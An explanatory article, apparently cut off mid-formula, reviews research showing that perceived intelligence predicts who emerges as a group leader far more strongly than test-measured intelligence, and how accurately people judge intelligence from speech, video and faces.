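# Measured and perceived intelligence as predictors of who becomes a leader

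## What is being compared, and why would the two differ?

Researchers who study intelligence and leadership ask whether more intelligent people are more likely to become leaders, and whether they lead better once they do. This work goes back to the First World War, when psychologists used the US Army's new intelligence tests to study its officers. A century of studies has since found that a person's score on an intelligence test only weakly predicts whether a group will take that person as its leader, while how intelligent the person seems to others predicts it much more strongly. Writers on artificial intelligence have cited this result when arguing about whether a very capable machine would gain power over people.

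In a hypothetical video call, four students must agree which of fifteen salvaged items matter most for survival after a crash landing on the moon. Nobody is in charge. Ana has the highest score of the four on an intelligence test taken two weeks earlier, but the others don't know her score. Ben speaks easily and sounds sure of his reasons, and the other two would call him the cleverest person on the call. If the group had to name a leader at the end, the evidence suggests that they would be more likely to choose Ben, though Ana's score would help her a little.

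### Becoming a leader and leading well

Leader emergence happens when a group comes to see, nominate or choose one of its members as leader, whether or not that person then leads well. Leader effectiveness is how well someone who is already a leader performs, as measured by other people's ratings or the group's results. Lord, Day and colleagues (2017), in *Leadership in Applied Psychology*, point out that studying emergence means comparing a person with other members of the same group, whereas studying effectiveness usually means comparing a leader with the leaders of other groups.

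The classic way to observe emergence is the leaderless group discussion, which the psychologist Bernard Bass introduced in 1949. The researcher gives a group a problem, appoints no leader and watches who takes the lead. Afterwards the members rate or nominate one another. *A New Approach to the Study of Emergent Leadership* (Smith, 1995) used a variant with 160 male students in groups of four. Each group ran a toy business for three fifteen-minute rounds, buying LEGO pieces, building cars and boats, and selling them for play money. Each man then rated his teammates on five questions, such as "How much did this individual contribute to the effectiveness of the task?" He also ranked everyone by how much he would want them as leader if the group met again. The ratings and rankings agreed closely.

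Leadership can be measured by trained observers as well as by teammates' opinions. In the thesis *Investigating the role of personal attributes in leadership emergence*, observers coded what each member did and ranked the members on leadership. Intelligence and dominance were related to both the observers' rankings and the teammates' judgments.

Effectiveness is harder to measure, because researchers often rely on people's impressions for that too. Härtel, Hoch and Back (2024), in *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups*, ran the moon exercise and similar survival tasks over Zoom with 364 people, each of whom took one turn as appointed leader. Group members rated the leader on emergence ("I can well imagine this person as a leader") and on effectiveness ("This person is an effective leader"). The researchers also scored each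 group's list by its distance from an expert list. The two ratings were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of .86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Neither was associated with better results. Effectiveness ratings had almost no correlation with the group's error (.06), and groups whose leaders rated higher on emergence did very slightly worse (.13). One short exercise is a noisy test of leadership, and since everyone had a turn in charge, "emergence" here means looking like a leader rather than winning the role. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat ratings of effectiveness as a measure of results.

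In *Trait-Based Perspectives of Leadership*, Zaccaro (2007) leaves open whether the same qualities help people become leaders and lead well. He gives the argument that they might, since people who have seen good leaders should learn what to look for. The evidence he cites against it includes Fred Luthans's 1988 comparison of managers who were promoted quickly with managers whose units performed well, though he grants that promotion is an imperfect match for emergence as a leader.

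### Measured and perceived intelligence

Measured intelligence, or "paper-and-pencil intelligence" in the older literature, is a score on a standardized test of mental ability. Smith used the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which allows 12 minutes for 50 questions, and counted the right answers. The 245 students he tested averaged about 28, with scores from 5 to 41. The publisher, Wonderlic, describes the current version as a mix of simple maths, logic, language, spatial and pattern questions that get harder as the test goes on. Although the test is short, its scores correlated .93 with full-scale IQ on the much longer Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale in a study that Smith cites.

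Perceived intelligence is other people's rating of how intelligent a person is. In the simplest version, raters answer the question "How intelligent is this person?" on a scale from 1 to 5. In Smith's version, the three teammates answered eight items on a five-point scale after the game.

In 1920, Kohs and Irle had professors at Reed College rate students entering the military on intelligence and leadership, and the two ratings correlated .52. This correlation is evidence about perceived intelligence, not about test scores.

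### How to read the numbers

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1. In Smith's groups, teammates' leadership ratings correlated .43 with test scores and .78 with perceived intelligence. If these measures follow a bell curve, then of two people chosen at random, the one with the higher test score also has the higher leadership rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For perceived intelligence, the figure is about 78%.

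Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance "explained", which is how much of the spread in one measure goes along with the other, whether or not one causes the other. The correlation of .43 becomes 18 percent, and the correlation of .78 becomes 61 percent.

Smith also measured dominance and general self-efficacy in the same two ways. General self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do what they set out to do.

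| Trait | Test score and leadership rating | Teammates' view of the trait and leadership rating | Test score and teammates' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .43 | .78 | .31 |
| General self-efficacy | .31 | .73 | .14 |
| Dominance | .21 | .79 | .14 |

The gap appears for all three traits, so its cause is not specific to intelligence. Part of it may come from the method. The same teammates filled in both forms in one sitting, and they could have given a man who had impressed them high marks on everything. Psychologists call a correlation that arises this way common-method variance. Smith cites an estimate that it can account for up to a quarter of the variance in this type of research, though he doubts that it explains much of his own result.

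Smith built every group around one man who was high on all three traits and one who was low on all three. Teammates judge a person against the rest of the group, so this guaranteed contrast probably made test scores look more important than they would be in a group that formed by chance.

No single study settles a correlation, so this field relies on meta-analysis, which pools many studies into one estimate. The estimate is usually an average that gives larger studies more weight. For example, if a study of 50 people finds a correlation of .10 and a study of 150 finds .30, the weighted average is .25. Results from small studies vary a good deal by chance. If the true correlation is .25, most studies of 50 people will report something between zero and .5, and a reader who compares a dozen of them may conclude that the findings conflict. Lord, Day and colleagues credit meta-analysis with reviving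 research on leaders' traits for roughly this reason.

Meta-analysts then often adjust the average correlation upward, first to correct for measurement error. Test scores and ratings vary somewhat from one measurement to the next, and this noise pulls correlations toward zero. To correct for it, analysts divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise. With reliabilities of .90 for the test and .70 for the leadership rating, an observed correlation of .20 becomes .25.

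Another adjustment corrects for range restriction, which weakens a correlation when the people in a study differ less on a trait than the whole population does. University students and army officers, for example, have already been selected partly for ability. If their scores spread 70 percent as widely as the population's, an observed correlation of .20 corresponds to about .28 in the population.

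The adjusted figure is called the corrected correlation and written ρ (rho). Lord, Day and colleagues warn that corrections can be too large. Also, someone who wants to know who will lead a seminar of students has no obvious use for a correlation calculated as if the students varied as much in intelligence as the general public.

A credibility interval describes how much the true correlation differs from one setting to another. Suppose the average corrected correlation is .25 and the true values vary around it with a standard deviation of .10. The 80 percent credibility interval then runs from .12 to .38, and the true correlation should fall inside it in four out of five settings. A confidence interval describes how uncertain the average is.

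### Why seeming intelligent might count for more

Group members can see who talks, who catches a mistake and who sounds certain, but not one another's test scores. In 1967, John Geier, who studied leadership in small groups, remarked on the difference between being intelligent and appearing intelligent.

According to implicit leadership theory, people carry a mental picture of a typical leader and grant leadership to those who match it, which would explain why appearing intelligent should matter. Eden and Leviatan coined the term in 1975, after finding that raters who had no information about a leader's behaviour still gave the usual pattern of answers on questionnaires meant to describe it. The pattern must have come, at least in part, from the raters' own ideas of what leaders do.

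Lord, Foti and De Vader (1984), in *A test of leadership categorization theory*, developed this into a theory of how people recognize a leader. Observers notice a few things about someone, compare them with a prototype (a bundle of the most typical attributes) and, if the match is close enough, classify the person as a leader. As Ho (2012) describes the theory in *Implicit Leadership Theories*, observers then let that person influence what they think and do. They may also assume the leader has typical traits that nobody has seen. Prototypes come at three levels of generality. The broadest separates leaders from everyone else, the next separates kinds of leader, such as political from educational ones, and the narrowest separates leaders within a kind, such as liberal from conservative politicians.

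To find out what the picture contains, the three researchers asked one group of participants to list the attributes of 11 kinds of leader, including business leaders and athletes. A second group rated how typical of a leader each attribute was. The researchers chose the final 59 attributes by how often people had mentioned them and how widely the kinds of leader shared them. Intelligence was the most typical of the 59, and participants listed it for 10 of the 11 kinds of leader. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the behaviour of a fictional manager, and readers saw more leadership in him when he behaved as leaders typically do.

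Later studies still find intelligence among the traits people associate with leaders. Offermann, Kennedy and Wirtz built a 41-trait scale in 1994 from attributes that people listed without being given a definition of "leader", and intelligence is one of its eight dimensions. Ho timed and scored people's snap responses to words to detect associations they might not state, and intelligence was among the few traits they linked to leaders on both measures. But these snap associations were almost unrelated to how people rated leaders they actually worked under. It is well established that intelligence is part of the common picture of a leader, but less clear how heavily people rely on it when they judge a particular person.

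Real ability still matters under this theory. Measured and perceived intelligence differ only because people judge one another's intelligence poorly. Smith's figures allow a rough check of how far perception explains the link between ability and leadership. If a high test score helped a man to lead only by making him seem intelligent, the correlation between score and leadership should be about the product of the two links, .31 times .78, or .24. Smith found .43, so either the eight items caught only part of the impression an able man made on his teammates, or ability also helped in some other way, perhaps by letting him work out which toys would sell at a profit.

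## What did the meta-analyses find?

For much of the twentieth century, textbooks taught that no trait reliably set leaders apart from other people. This claim was based on two reviews of the research, by Ralph Stogdill in 1948 and Richard Mann in 1959. Stogdill and Mann lacked the tools to pool the studies they read, and neither found a trait that distinguished leaders in every kind of situation.

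Lord, De Vader and Alliger (1986), in *A meta-analysis of the relation between personality traits and leadership perceptions*, argued that later writers had misread both reviews. The studies Mann reviewed were about leader emergence, although his title mentions "performance in small groups", but textbook authors cited him as evidence about how well leaders perform.

The three researchers then applied meta-analysis to leader emergence. They pooled 18 correlations between intelligence and leadership perceptions, meaning how much other people saw someone as a leader. The average correlation was .37, or .50 after correction. The corrected figure is large for this field, and it was the best available estimate for the next eighteen years. The researchers also concluded that the studies disagreed mainly because their methods differed, and that psychologists might not need separate theories for separate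 situations.

### The 2004 meta-analysis

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, cut that estimate roughly in half. They found 96 sources with usable data, containing 151 separate samples and 40,652 people. They sorted the correlations by how the original researchers had measured intelligence and leadership. Intelligence was measured by tests or by other people's ratings. Leadership was measured as either emergence or effectiveness, and effectiveness was based on either ratings or objective results, such as how well the group performed.

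Across all the studies, the average correlation between intelligence and leadership was .17. Correcting for measurement error raised it to .21, and also correcting for range restriction raised it to .27. The 80 percent credibility interval around the .27 runs from .05 to .48. So in most settings more intelligent people have some advantage, but its size ranges from almost nothing to about the average reported in the 1986 analysis.

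The overall average mixes test scores with ratings, and the results look very different once they are apart.

| Intelligence | Leadership | Not corrected for range restriction | Corrected for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures | All measures | .21 | .27 |
| Perceived intelligence | Emergence | .60 | .65 |
| Measured intelligence | Emergence | .19 | .25 |
| Measured intelligence | Effectiveness, rated by others | .15 | .17 |
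| Measured intelligence | Effectiveness, from the group's results | .25 | .33 |

In the second and third rows of the table, perceived intelligence correlates with leader emergence about three times as strongly as measured intelligence does. But the figure for perceived intelligence pools only nine correlations, which vary widely, while the one for measured intelligence pools 65.

Smith's LEGO groups showed the same gap, but his correlation for test scores was more than twice as high, probably because he had built a strong contrast into each group.

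For predicting who will lead a real group, whose members have usually been through some selection already, .19 is a better guide than .25.

### Why the estimate fell from .50 to about .25

The two meta-analyses differ in scope, but this can't explain much of the fall in the average. Lord, De Vader and Alliger looked only at whether people were seen as leaders, while Judge and colleagues also included how well leaders performed. Adding performance would lower the average if intelligence mattered more for emergence than for effectiveness, but the figure for test scores and emergence alone is still only .25.

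The corrections don't explain the gap either. The raw averages were already far apart, at .37 in the 1986 meta-analysis and .17 in Judge and colleagues' analysis. The correction was also proportionally larger in Judge and colleagues' analysis, where it multiplied the raw average by about 1.6, compared with about 1.35 in 1986.

A third difference is the number of studies. A collection of only 18 correlations can be unrepresentative, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between .27 and .50. The credibility interval in the 2004 analysis implies that true correlations vary between settings with a standard deviation of about .17, so the average true correlation in 18 randomly chosen settings would typically fall within about .04 of the overall average. Sampling error within small studies would widen that range somewhat, but the gap is .23. The 18 studies were probably unusual in some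 systematic way. They came largely from the older research that Mann had reviewed, and Antonakis (2009), in *Predictors of leadership*, describes the early work on leaders' traits as full of methodological errors.

The remaining difference is that Judge and colleagues reported test scores and ratings separately. The correlation was .19 for test scores and .60 for ratings, so an average over both depends heavily on the share of each. If a quarter of the studies in a collection used ratings, for example, the average would be about .29, roughly 50% higher than for tests alone. Any ratings among the 18 older correlations would have raised their average.

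Whatever the exact cause, the later estimate deserves more weight for measured intelligence because it is based on several times as many correlations and does not mix two kinds of measure. Yet in 2009, Antonakis still gave the older figure of .50 as the meta-analytic correlation between intelligence and emergence. He also cited the .33 for objective effectiveness from the 2004 analysis, called both figures "pretty impressive", and wrote that no other trait studied in this way had as strong a relation to leadership. His case is fair for effectiveness, but for emergence he chose the higher estimate even though the lower one was newer and based on more correlations.

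### What the correlations mean for two people

A correlation of .19 is hard to picture. An easier question is how often, if you pick two people at random, the one who is higher on intelligence is also higher on leadership. If the two measures follow a bell curve together, the answer is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. With no correlation, the formula gives one half, which is a coin flip. With a perfect correlation, it gives 1.

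The formula comes from geometry. The differences between two people in intelligence and in leadership, each in standard units, have the same correlation, r, as the original measures. The leadership difference is therefore r times the intelligence difference, plus √(1 − r²) times unrelated noise. On a graph of many pairs of people, with the intelligence difference on one axis and the noise on the other, the points form a round cloud, so the share of points in any wedge depends only on the wedge's angle. The pairs in which the more intelligent person also ranks higher on leadership fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of 90 degrees plus arcsin(r). Dividing that angle by 180 degrees gives the probability.

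For r = .60 the extra angle is about 37 degrees, so the probability is 127/180, or about 70%. For r = .19 it is 11 degrees, and the probability is about 56%.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Higher on one is also higher on the other |
|---|---|---|
| .15 | Measured intelligence and rated effectiveness | 55% |
| .19 | Measured intelligence and emergence | 56% |
| .25 | Measured intelligence and group results | 58% |
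| .50 | The 1986 estimate | 67% |
| .60 | Perceived intelligence and emergence | 70% |

Perceived intelligence predicts who becomes a leader better than measured intelligence does, but the size of the gap depends on the scale. Its correlation with leadership is about three times as large, and it explains ten times as much of the variance (36 percent against 3.6 percent). When guessing which of two people will become the leader, choosing the one with the higher test score beats a coin flip by 6 percentage points, and choosing the one rated more intelligent beats it by 20. All three comparisons are correct, but the last is closest to what an observer would notice.

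In a group of four, the person with the highest test score would get the highest leadership rating 25% of the time by chance, and about 32% of the time if test scores and leadership ratings have a correlation of .19. The person whom the others think most intelligent would get the highest leadership rating a little more than half the time.

Larger differences in intelligence give larger advantages. Suppose one person has an IQ of 130, which is two standard deviations above the average, and another has an average IQ. At r = .19, the first person would rank higher on leadership about 61% of the time. If they differed by as much in perceived intelligence, the first person would rank higher about 86% of the time, at r = .60. Both figures assume that each extra point of intelligence adds as much to leadership at the top of the scale as in the middle, and the averages in a meta-analysis can't show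 whether it does.

### Intelligence and how well leaders do

Judge and colleagues found that, across all the studies, intelligence correlated equally well with objective and perceptual measures of leadership effectiveness. But among leaders already in the role whose intelligence was measured by a test, the correlation was .25 with the group's results and only .15 with other people's ratings. Antonakis took this difference as a sign that observers are not very impressed by intelligent people.

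His reading fits the finding of Härtel, Hoch and Back that ratings of a leader can be almost unrelated to how well the group does. It also raises the possibility that groups undervalue intelligence, since test scores correlate slightly more with good results (.25) than with being chosen as leader (.19). But the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion, especially since the two numbers come from such different kinds of study.

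The wide credibility interval suggests that intelligence matters more in some situations than in others. Judge and colleagues tested one explanation, the psychologist Fred Fiedler's cognitive resource theory. According to Fiedler, a leader's intelligence can help the group only if the leader is able to think clearly, which stress makes harder, and then tells people what to do. The meta-analysis supported both parts of the theory. Intelligence predicted leadership when leaders were under little stress but not when they were under a lot, and it mattered more when leaders were directive.

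Antonakis disputes the result on stress because Judge and colleagues left out 13 samples that Fiedler and Link had published in 1994, although methods for combining such results existed by then. In most of those samples, intelligence was associated with better performance under both high and low stress, and if anything the relation was stronger under high stress. Thirteen samples are a large omission from a comparison that divides the studies into smaller sets, so it remains unclear whether stress weakens the advantage of intelligent leaders.

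### Is leadership unusual?

Judge and colleagues assessed whether .27 was small by comparing it with the correlation between intelligence and job performance in general. The accepted figure for that was .51, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter had published in 1998. Intelligence seemed to matter a great deal for doing a job but only about half as much for leading, which made leadership look like an exception.

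The estimate for job performance has since fallen too, which changes the comparison with leadership. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Sackett and colleagues (2023) noted that the best-known data on the question were more than fifty years old. They pooled only studies from the current century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The raw correlation was .16, almost the same as the .17 for leadership, and the corrected correlation was .22.

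That corrected figure accounts for error in the measures of performance. It also accounts for range restriction, but only in predictive studies, which test people first and measure their performance later. Schmidt and Hunter's much larger figure depended on much larger corrections. In a 2022 paper, Sackett and other colleagues had already reexamined meta-analyses of twentieth-century data and reduced the .51 to .31.

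This .31 is probably the fairest comparison for Judge and colleagues' .27, since the studies they pooled also come mostly from the twentieth century. The .22 for recent studies of job performance falls between their two corrected figures, .21 and .27. On either comparison, intelligence predicts leadership about as well as it predicts job performance.

Some psychologists think Sackett's estimates are too low. They argue that employers often select people for mental ability, which would make range restriction more common than he allows. They also say he should have taken job complexity into account. That matters here because leading is a complex job, and intelligence seems to predict performance better in complex jobs than in simple ones. If the critics are right, intelligence may still predict leadership less well than it predicts performance in comparable work. But they are disputing the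 corrections, which don't affect the raw correlations of .16 and .17.

Personality predicts leader emergence somewhat better than intelligence tests do. *Personality and leadership* (2002), by Judge and other colleagues, is a meta-analysis of 222 correlations from 73 samples. It covers the "Big Five", the broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. Antonakis reports that extraversion and conscientiousness each correlated .33 with emergence, openness to experience .24, neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious and low) -.24, and agreeableness only .05. Together, the five traits correlated .53 with emergence.

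Some of these traits predict who becomes a leader better than they predict how effective that leader will be. The correlation for conscientiousness drops from .33 for emergence to .16 for effectiveness, and for extraversion from .33 to .24. The correlation for test scores drops less, from .19 to .15, when other people rate the leader's effectiveness, and test scores correlate more strongly with the group's results than with emergence.

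Later meta-analyses have mostly studied personality. In *Who emerges as a leader?*, Ensari, Riggio and colleagues (2011) combined 196 results on individual differences from 45 studies that used the leaderless group discussion. Extraversion and authoritarian personality stood out. In *Personality and Leadership*, Javalagi, Newman and Li (2024) updated the 2002 analysis, with 120 samples and 32,579 people for emergence alone.

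Nobody seems to have published an update of that size on intelligence and leader emergence, so the 2004 figures are still the main ones. Later research has been reasonably consistent with them. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a 2023 systematic review, covers four meta-analyses of intelligence and various aspects of leadership and reports a correlation of about .20.

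### Who ends up in charge at work

In most studies of emergence, researchers watch a group for an hour or so. They can also look at who holds a leading position after years at work. This has the advantage that the positions are real, but it is a different outcome, because employers usually appoint managers and consider qualifications and experience as well as whom colleagues would follow.

Daly, Egan and O'Reilly (2015), in *Childhood General Cognitive Ability Predicts Leadership Role Occupancy*, used two large British studies that followed people from childhood, and tracked the jobs of 17,000 of them over four decades. On average, each additional standard deviation of cognitive ability in childhood raised the probability of holding a leadership role by 6.2 percentage points.

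The researchers also compared children who scored one standard deviation above the average with those who scored one standard deviation below it. In the first group of Britons, 37.3% of the higher-scoring children later held leadership positions, compared with 25.4% of the lower-scoring children. In the second group, the figures were 27.8% and 15.1%. People with higher childhood scores also tended to supervise more employees.

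If the tendency to become a leader follows a bell curve, and people above a certain point on it hold leading positions, the gaps between these percentages correspond to correlations of roughly .17 and .22. Those are close to the meta-analysis's correlation of .19 between test scores and leader emergence, even though the outcome here is a job decades later rather than a rating by teammates after a short task.

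The study by Daly and colleagues is good evidence that the small advantage is real. The children took their tests long before anyone could have promoted them, so being a leader can't have raised their scores, and no rater judged both their intelligence and their leadership. But the study can't show that intelligence helped because colleagues or employers noticed it. Education accounted for part of the link, which suggests a less direct route: able children get more qualifications, and employers ask for qualifications when they appoint managers.

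Genetic research has produced a similar number. *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being* (2022) reports a genetic correlation of .20 between intelligence and holding a leadership position, with a confidence interval from .11 to .30. A genetic correlation measures how much the genetic differences associated with one trait are also associated with another. The genetic correlation between willingness to take risks and leadership was .40. These figures concern only inherited influences, so their agreement with the ordinary correlations is no more than suggestive.

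*Intelligence, personality, and management level* (2024) covers more than 50,000 working adults who took the General Intelligence Assessment, a commercial test that employers use, which has five short parts. The most senior managers had the highest scores, particularly on word meaning and speed with numbers, but age predicted seniority better than any part of the test. In a sample of 2,368 people who had also taken a personality test, personality explained a further 4 percent of the variance in seniority after accounting for intelligence, whereas intelligence explained less than 1 percent after accounting for personality.

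Zadorozhny, Petrides and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Leadership Status Through Trait Emotional Intelligence and Cognitive Ability*, found an even weaker link between intelligence and being a leader. They analysed 6,247 employees in the United Kingdom, about 65% of them managers, who had taken the same intelligence test and filled in a 153-item questionnaire about how they handle emotions and other people. The questionnaire measures what psychologists call trait emotional intelligence, but people describe themselves in it, so there are no right or wrong answers.

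The researchers used these scores, along with age, sex, education and whether the person worked full time, to predict who was a manager. None of the five parts of the intelligence test was a statistically significant predictor. The strongest predictor in the questionnaire was sociability, which covers assertiveness, social awareness and managing other people's emotions. Each additional point on its seven-point scale multiplied the odds of being a manager by 2.73, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%.

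The researchers then tried machine-learning methods that can detect more complicated patterns. The best of these classified people only slightly more accurately than the ordinary statistical model. It relied most on age, then about equally on education and sociability. Intelligence still contributed little.

This result is weaker evidence against intelligence than it appears. If able people become managers partly because they do well in education, a calculation that holds education constant removes part of the effect of ability. Zadorozhny and colleagues acknowledge that education may reflect some of the differences in intelligence. They also mention an earlier study with the same test, in which all five parts predicted management level when the researchers controlled only for age and sex. Sociability could also be a result of the job as well as a reason for getting it, because people who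 manage others every day may come to describe themselves as more assertive.

A test score with a raw correlation of .17 explains only about 3 percent of the variance, so a few related predictors can account for all of it. The findings of Daly and colleagues and of Zadorozhny and colleagues are therefore compatible. Intelligence gives people a modest advantage in becoming leaders at work, and much of that advantage may come through their education and how they deal with others.

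In the introduction to their 2025 study, Zadorozhny and colleagues mix up the two kinds of intelligence. They cite Judge and colleagues for a correlation of .65 between cognitive ability and leader emergence, but that is the correlation for perceived intelligence. The correlation for intelligence measured by tests is .25.

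## How well can people tell who is intelligent?

When strangers watch someone on video or talk with them for a few minutes, their ratings of that person's intelligence usually correlate only about .1 to .4 with the person's test score. People can judge intelligence better than chance, but they misjudge many of the people they meet. It therefore matters whether a correlation with leadership is based on measured or perceived intelligence.

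### The lens model

Psychologists often analyse judgments of intelligence with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge things they can't observe directly. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of predicting the weather from today's temperature and rainfall. These are cues, or visible but imperfect signs of something hidden, and the forecaster sees the coming weather only through them, as if through a lens.

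In the model, intelligence affects how people talk, behave and perhaps look, and each of these signs is a cue. A cue's validity is its correlation with intelligence test scores. Observers base their ratings on some of these cues, and the correlation between a cue and the ratings measures how much observers use it. Accuracy is the correlation between the ratings and the test scores, and it is high only if observers use valid cues.

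Suppose there are just two cues, clear speech and good looks. Clear speech has a correlation of .40 with test scores, and good looks have none. Observers' ratings correlate .30 with clear speech and .50 with good looks. If the two cues are unrelated to each other, accuracy is each cue's validity multiplied by its use, added together:

.40 × .30 + 0 × .50 = .12

These observers make some use of a valid cue, clear speech, but looks sway them more. If their ratings correlated .60 with clear speech and .10 with looks, accuracy would double to .24. Even observers who went by clear speech alone could reach only .40, because some intelligent people don't speak clearly.

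Agreement among observers about who is intelligent is weak evidence that they are right, because observers who all judge by looks will agree with one another and make the same mistakes.

### What observers learn from listening

Gifford and Reynolds (2001), in *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence*, applied the lens model to intelligence using 13 audible and visible cues. Some observers saw and heard the people they were judging, while others only heard them, only saw them or read a transcript. Five cues together accounted for nearly half the variance in measured intelligence, so an observer who weighted them ideally would have reached an accuracy of almost .7. That figure is probably optimistic, since a formula fitted to one set of people usually does worse on the next, but it suggests that behaviour contains far more information about intelligence than observers use.

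Audible cues were much more closely related to both the test scores and the observers' judgments than visible cues were. Observers who only listened were more accurate than those who also saw the person, so seeing the person may have made their judgments worse.

In an experiment published by Peter Borkenau and Anette Liebler in 1993, strangers watched 90-second films of adults reading a weather report and rated the readers' intelligence. Their ratings correlated .38 with the readers' test scores when the film had sound, but did not correlate significantly when it was silent, according to *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women* (Kleisner, Chvátalová and Flegr, 2014).

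In a later, much larger study, *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence*, Borkenau, Mauer and colleagues (2004) filmed 600 people doing 15 short tasks, such as introducing themselves, telling a joke and solving a logical problem. Observers' ratings of intelligence from these clips strongly predicted test scores. How a person read short sentences aloud was an especially good predictor. This may be because everyone reads the same words, so being talkative or charming helps little, and because someone who doesn't understand a sentence is likely to stress it wrongly.

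Ben, in the video call at the start, impressed his teammates partly because he spoke easily. Researchers disagree about whether fluent speech is a valid cue to intelligence. Kleisner and colleagues cite a correlation of .53 between measured intelligence and ratings of fluency. But Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive*, describe Gifford and Reynolds's result differently, saying that fluent speakers seemed more intelligent but did not score higher. If their account is right, fluency misleads observers, as dominance and confidence can.

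### Does more time help?

People in a group that has just met form impressions of one another within minutes. Carney, Colvin and Hall (2007), in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, tested how accurate such brief impressions are. They filmed pairs of students getting to know each other for five minutes and chose 30 of the students to be judged. Each of 334 observers watched clips of ten of these 30 and guessed which of five bands each one's IQ fell in, from "93 and below" to "127 and above". The students had taken the Wonderlic test, as Smith's students had.

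On average, an observer's guesses correlated .22 with the scores. Longer clips did not make the guesses more accurate. Accuracy was .24 for five-second clips, .24 for one-minute clips and .21 for the whole conversation, though only 24 observers watched all of it. Accuracy depended more on which part of the conversation a clip came from than on its length. It was .11 for clips from the first minute, .30 for the third and .26 for the fifth. Carney and colleagues suggest that strangers are awkward at first and reveal more once they relax. If so, first impressions in a new group are based on the least informative part of the conversation.

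Nora Murphy's earlier study with Hall and Colvin, published in 2003, also found that strangers could judge intelligence from a minute of conversation. Driebe and colleagues cite it, along with work by Gifford and Reynolds, as evidence that some behaviours are related to both measured and perceived intelligence. In the lens model, these behaviours make accurate judgment possible.

Some people judge intelligence more accurately than others. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* that Christoph Heine and colleagues showed 198 people 50 one-minute videos of people whose intelligence they had tested. The people in the videos read a weather report, described a recent enjoyable experience, explained the word "symmetry" or acted in a short roleplay. Observers were more accurate if they were more intelligent, better at recognizing emotions or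 more satisfied with their lives. The better judges relied on how clearly people articulated their words, the vocabulary they used and what they said.

In Heine's study, empathy, openness and curiosity about other people made no difference to how accurately observers judged intelligence. Neither did gender, although Murphy's study and Carney and colleagues' study had both found women somewhat more accurate than men. Most of the observers were students, many of them in psychology, so they may have known better than most people what to listen for.

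The result about intelligent observers implies that a group of able people should be fairly good at spotting its most able member. Less able groups should be worse at it, even though they have the most to gain from finding that person.

### Judging from a photograph

Photographs contain no speech, so observers have only the cues that Gifford and Reynolds found least useful. Kleisner and colleagues photographed 80 biology students in Prague, 40 men and 40 women, with neutral expressions and no make-up or jewellery. Eighty-five people rated how intelligent each face looked, and another 75 rated how attractive it was.

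Ratings of attractiveness and perceived intelligence correlated .76. Different people gave the two ratings, so the correlation can't come from individual raters giving faces they liked high marks on everything. For women's faces the correlation was .90, which means attractiveness accounted for about 81 percent of the variance in how intelligent the women looked. Yet attractiveness had no significant relationship with the students' IQ scores. Long faces with wide-set eyes and larger noses also looked more intelligent, but face shape had no detectable relationship with IQ either.

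The raters still had some success with the men, whose apparent intelligence was related to their IQ scores, but not with the women. With only 40 faces of each sex, a correlation can easily be off by .3 in either direction, so this difference may well be due to chance.

A study twenty times as large supports that suspicion. Lee, Hibbs and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the accuracy of perceptions of intelligence based on heritable facial features*, used photographs and IQ scores from 1,660 twins and their siblings in Australia and the United States, most aged 16 to 22. Research assistants rated the faces for intelligence, and their average ratings correlated .15 with IQ. The researchers also ran each analysis separately by sex and reported no such difference.

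They also measured individual features of the faces, which makes it possible to see the lens model at work on real data.

| Cue in the photograph | Correlation with perceived intelligence | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | .34 | .01 |
| Upturned corners of the mouth | .25 | .00 |
| Open eyelids | .12 | .01 |
| Taller face | .11 | .06 |
| Larger nose | .09 | .04 |
| Wide-set eyes | .08 | .06 |

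The cues that affected the ratings most were the least valid. Multiplying across each row and adding up the results, as in the example of speech and looks, gives an accuracy of about .02. The sum is rough because the cues overlap, but it is far below the .15 that Lee and colleagues observed. The raters must have picked up valid cues that these measurements missed, perhaps grooming or expression.

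In an experiment described in the University of St Andrews' *Smart at first sight*, digitally altering only the smile and the openness of the eyes made the same face look more or less intelligent. Both cues also change when people are tired, so a bad night's sleep can make someone look less intelligent the next day.

Adults who judge intelligence by attractiveness may be using a cue that works a little for children and hardly at all for other adults. Zebrowitz, Hall and colleagues (2002), in *Looking smart and looking good*, found that people judged children's intelligence from photographs more accurately than chance, and that relying on attractiveness could explain this. Kleisner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which attractiveness was modestly related to ability in children but unrelated to it in adults.

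### One observer or several

Studies report accuracy in two ways that are easy to confuse. Researchers can calculate how accurate each observer is and take the average, or they can average all the observers' ratings of each person and correlate those averages with the test scores. Averaging the ratings first gives higher figures because the observers' individual quirks cancel out.

Ratings pooled across many people can correlate with measured intelligence much more strongly than one person's ratings do. In the study by Kleisner and colleagues, IQ explained about a fifth of the variance in the pooled ratings of men that remained after controlling for age and attractiveness, equivalent to a correlation of about .45. The average correlation for a single rater, controlling for attractiveness, was .06. In a video study by Driebe and colleagues, the correlation was .34 for pooled ratings and .22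 for a single observer, even after correcting for errors in the intelligence tests.

If one observer's accuracy is r, and the ratings of any two observers correlate a on average, the pooled ratings of k observers have an accuracy of

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)a))

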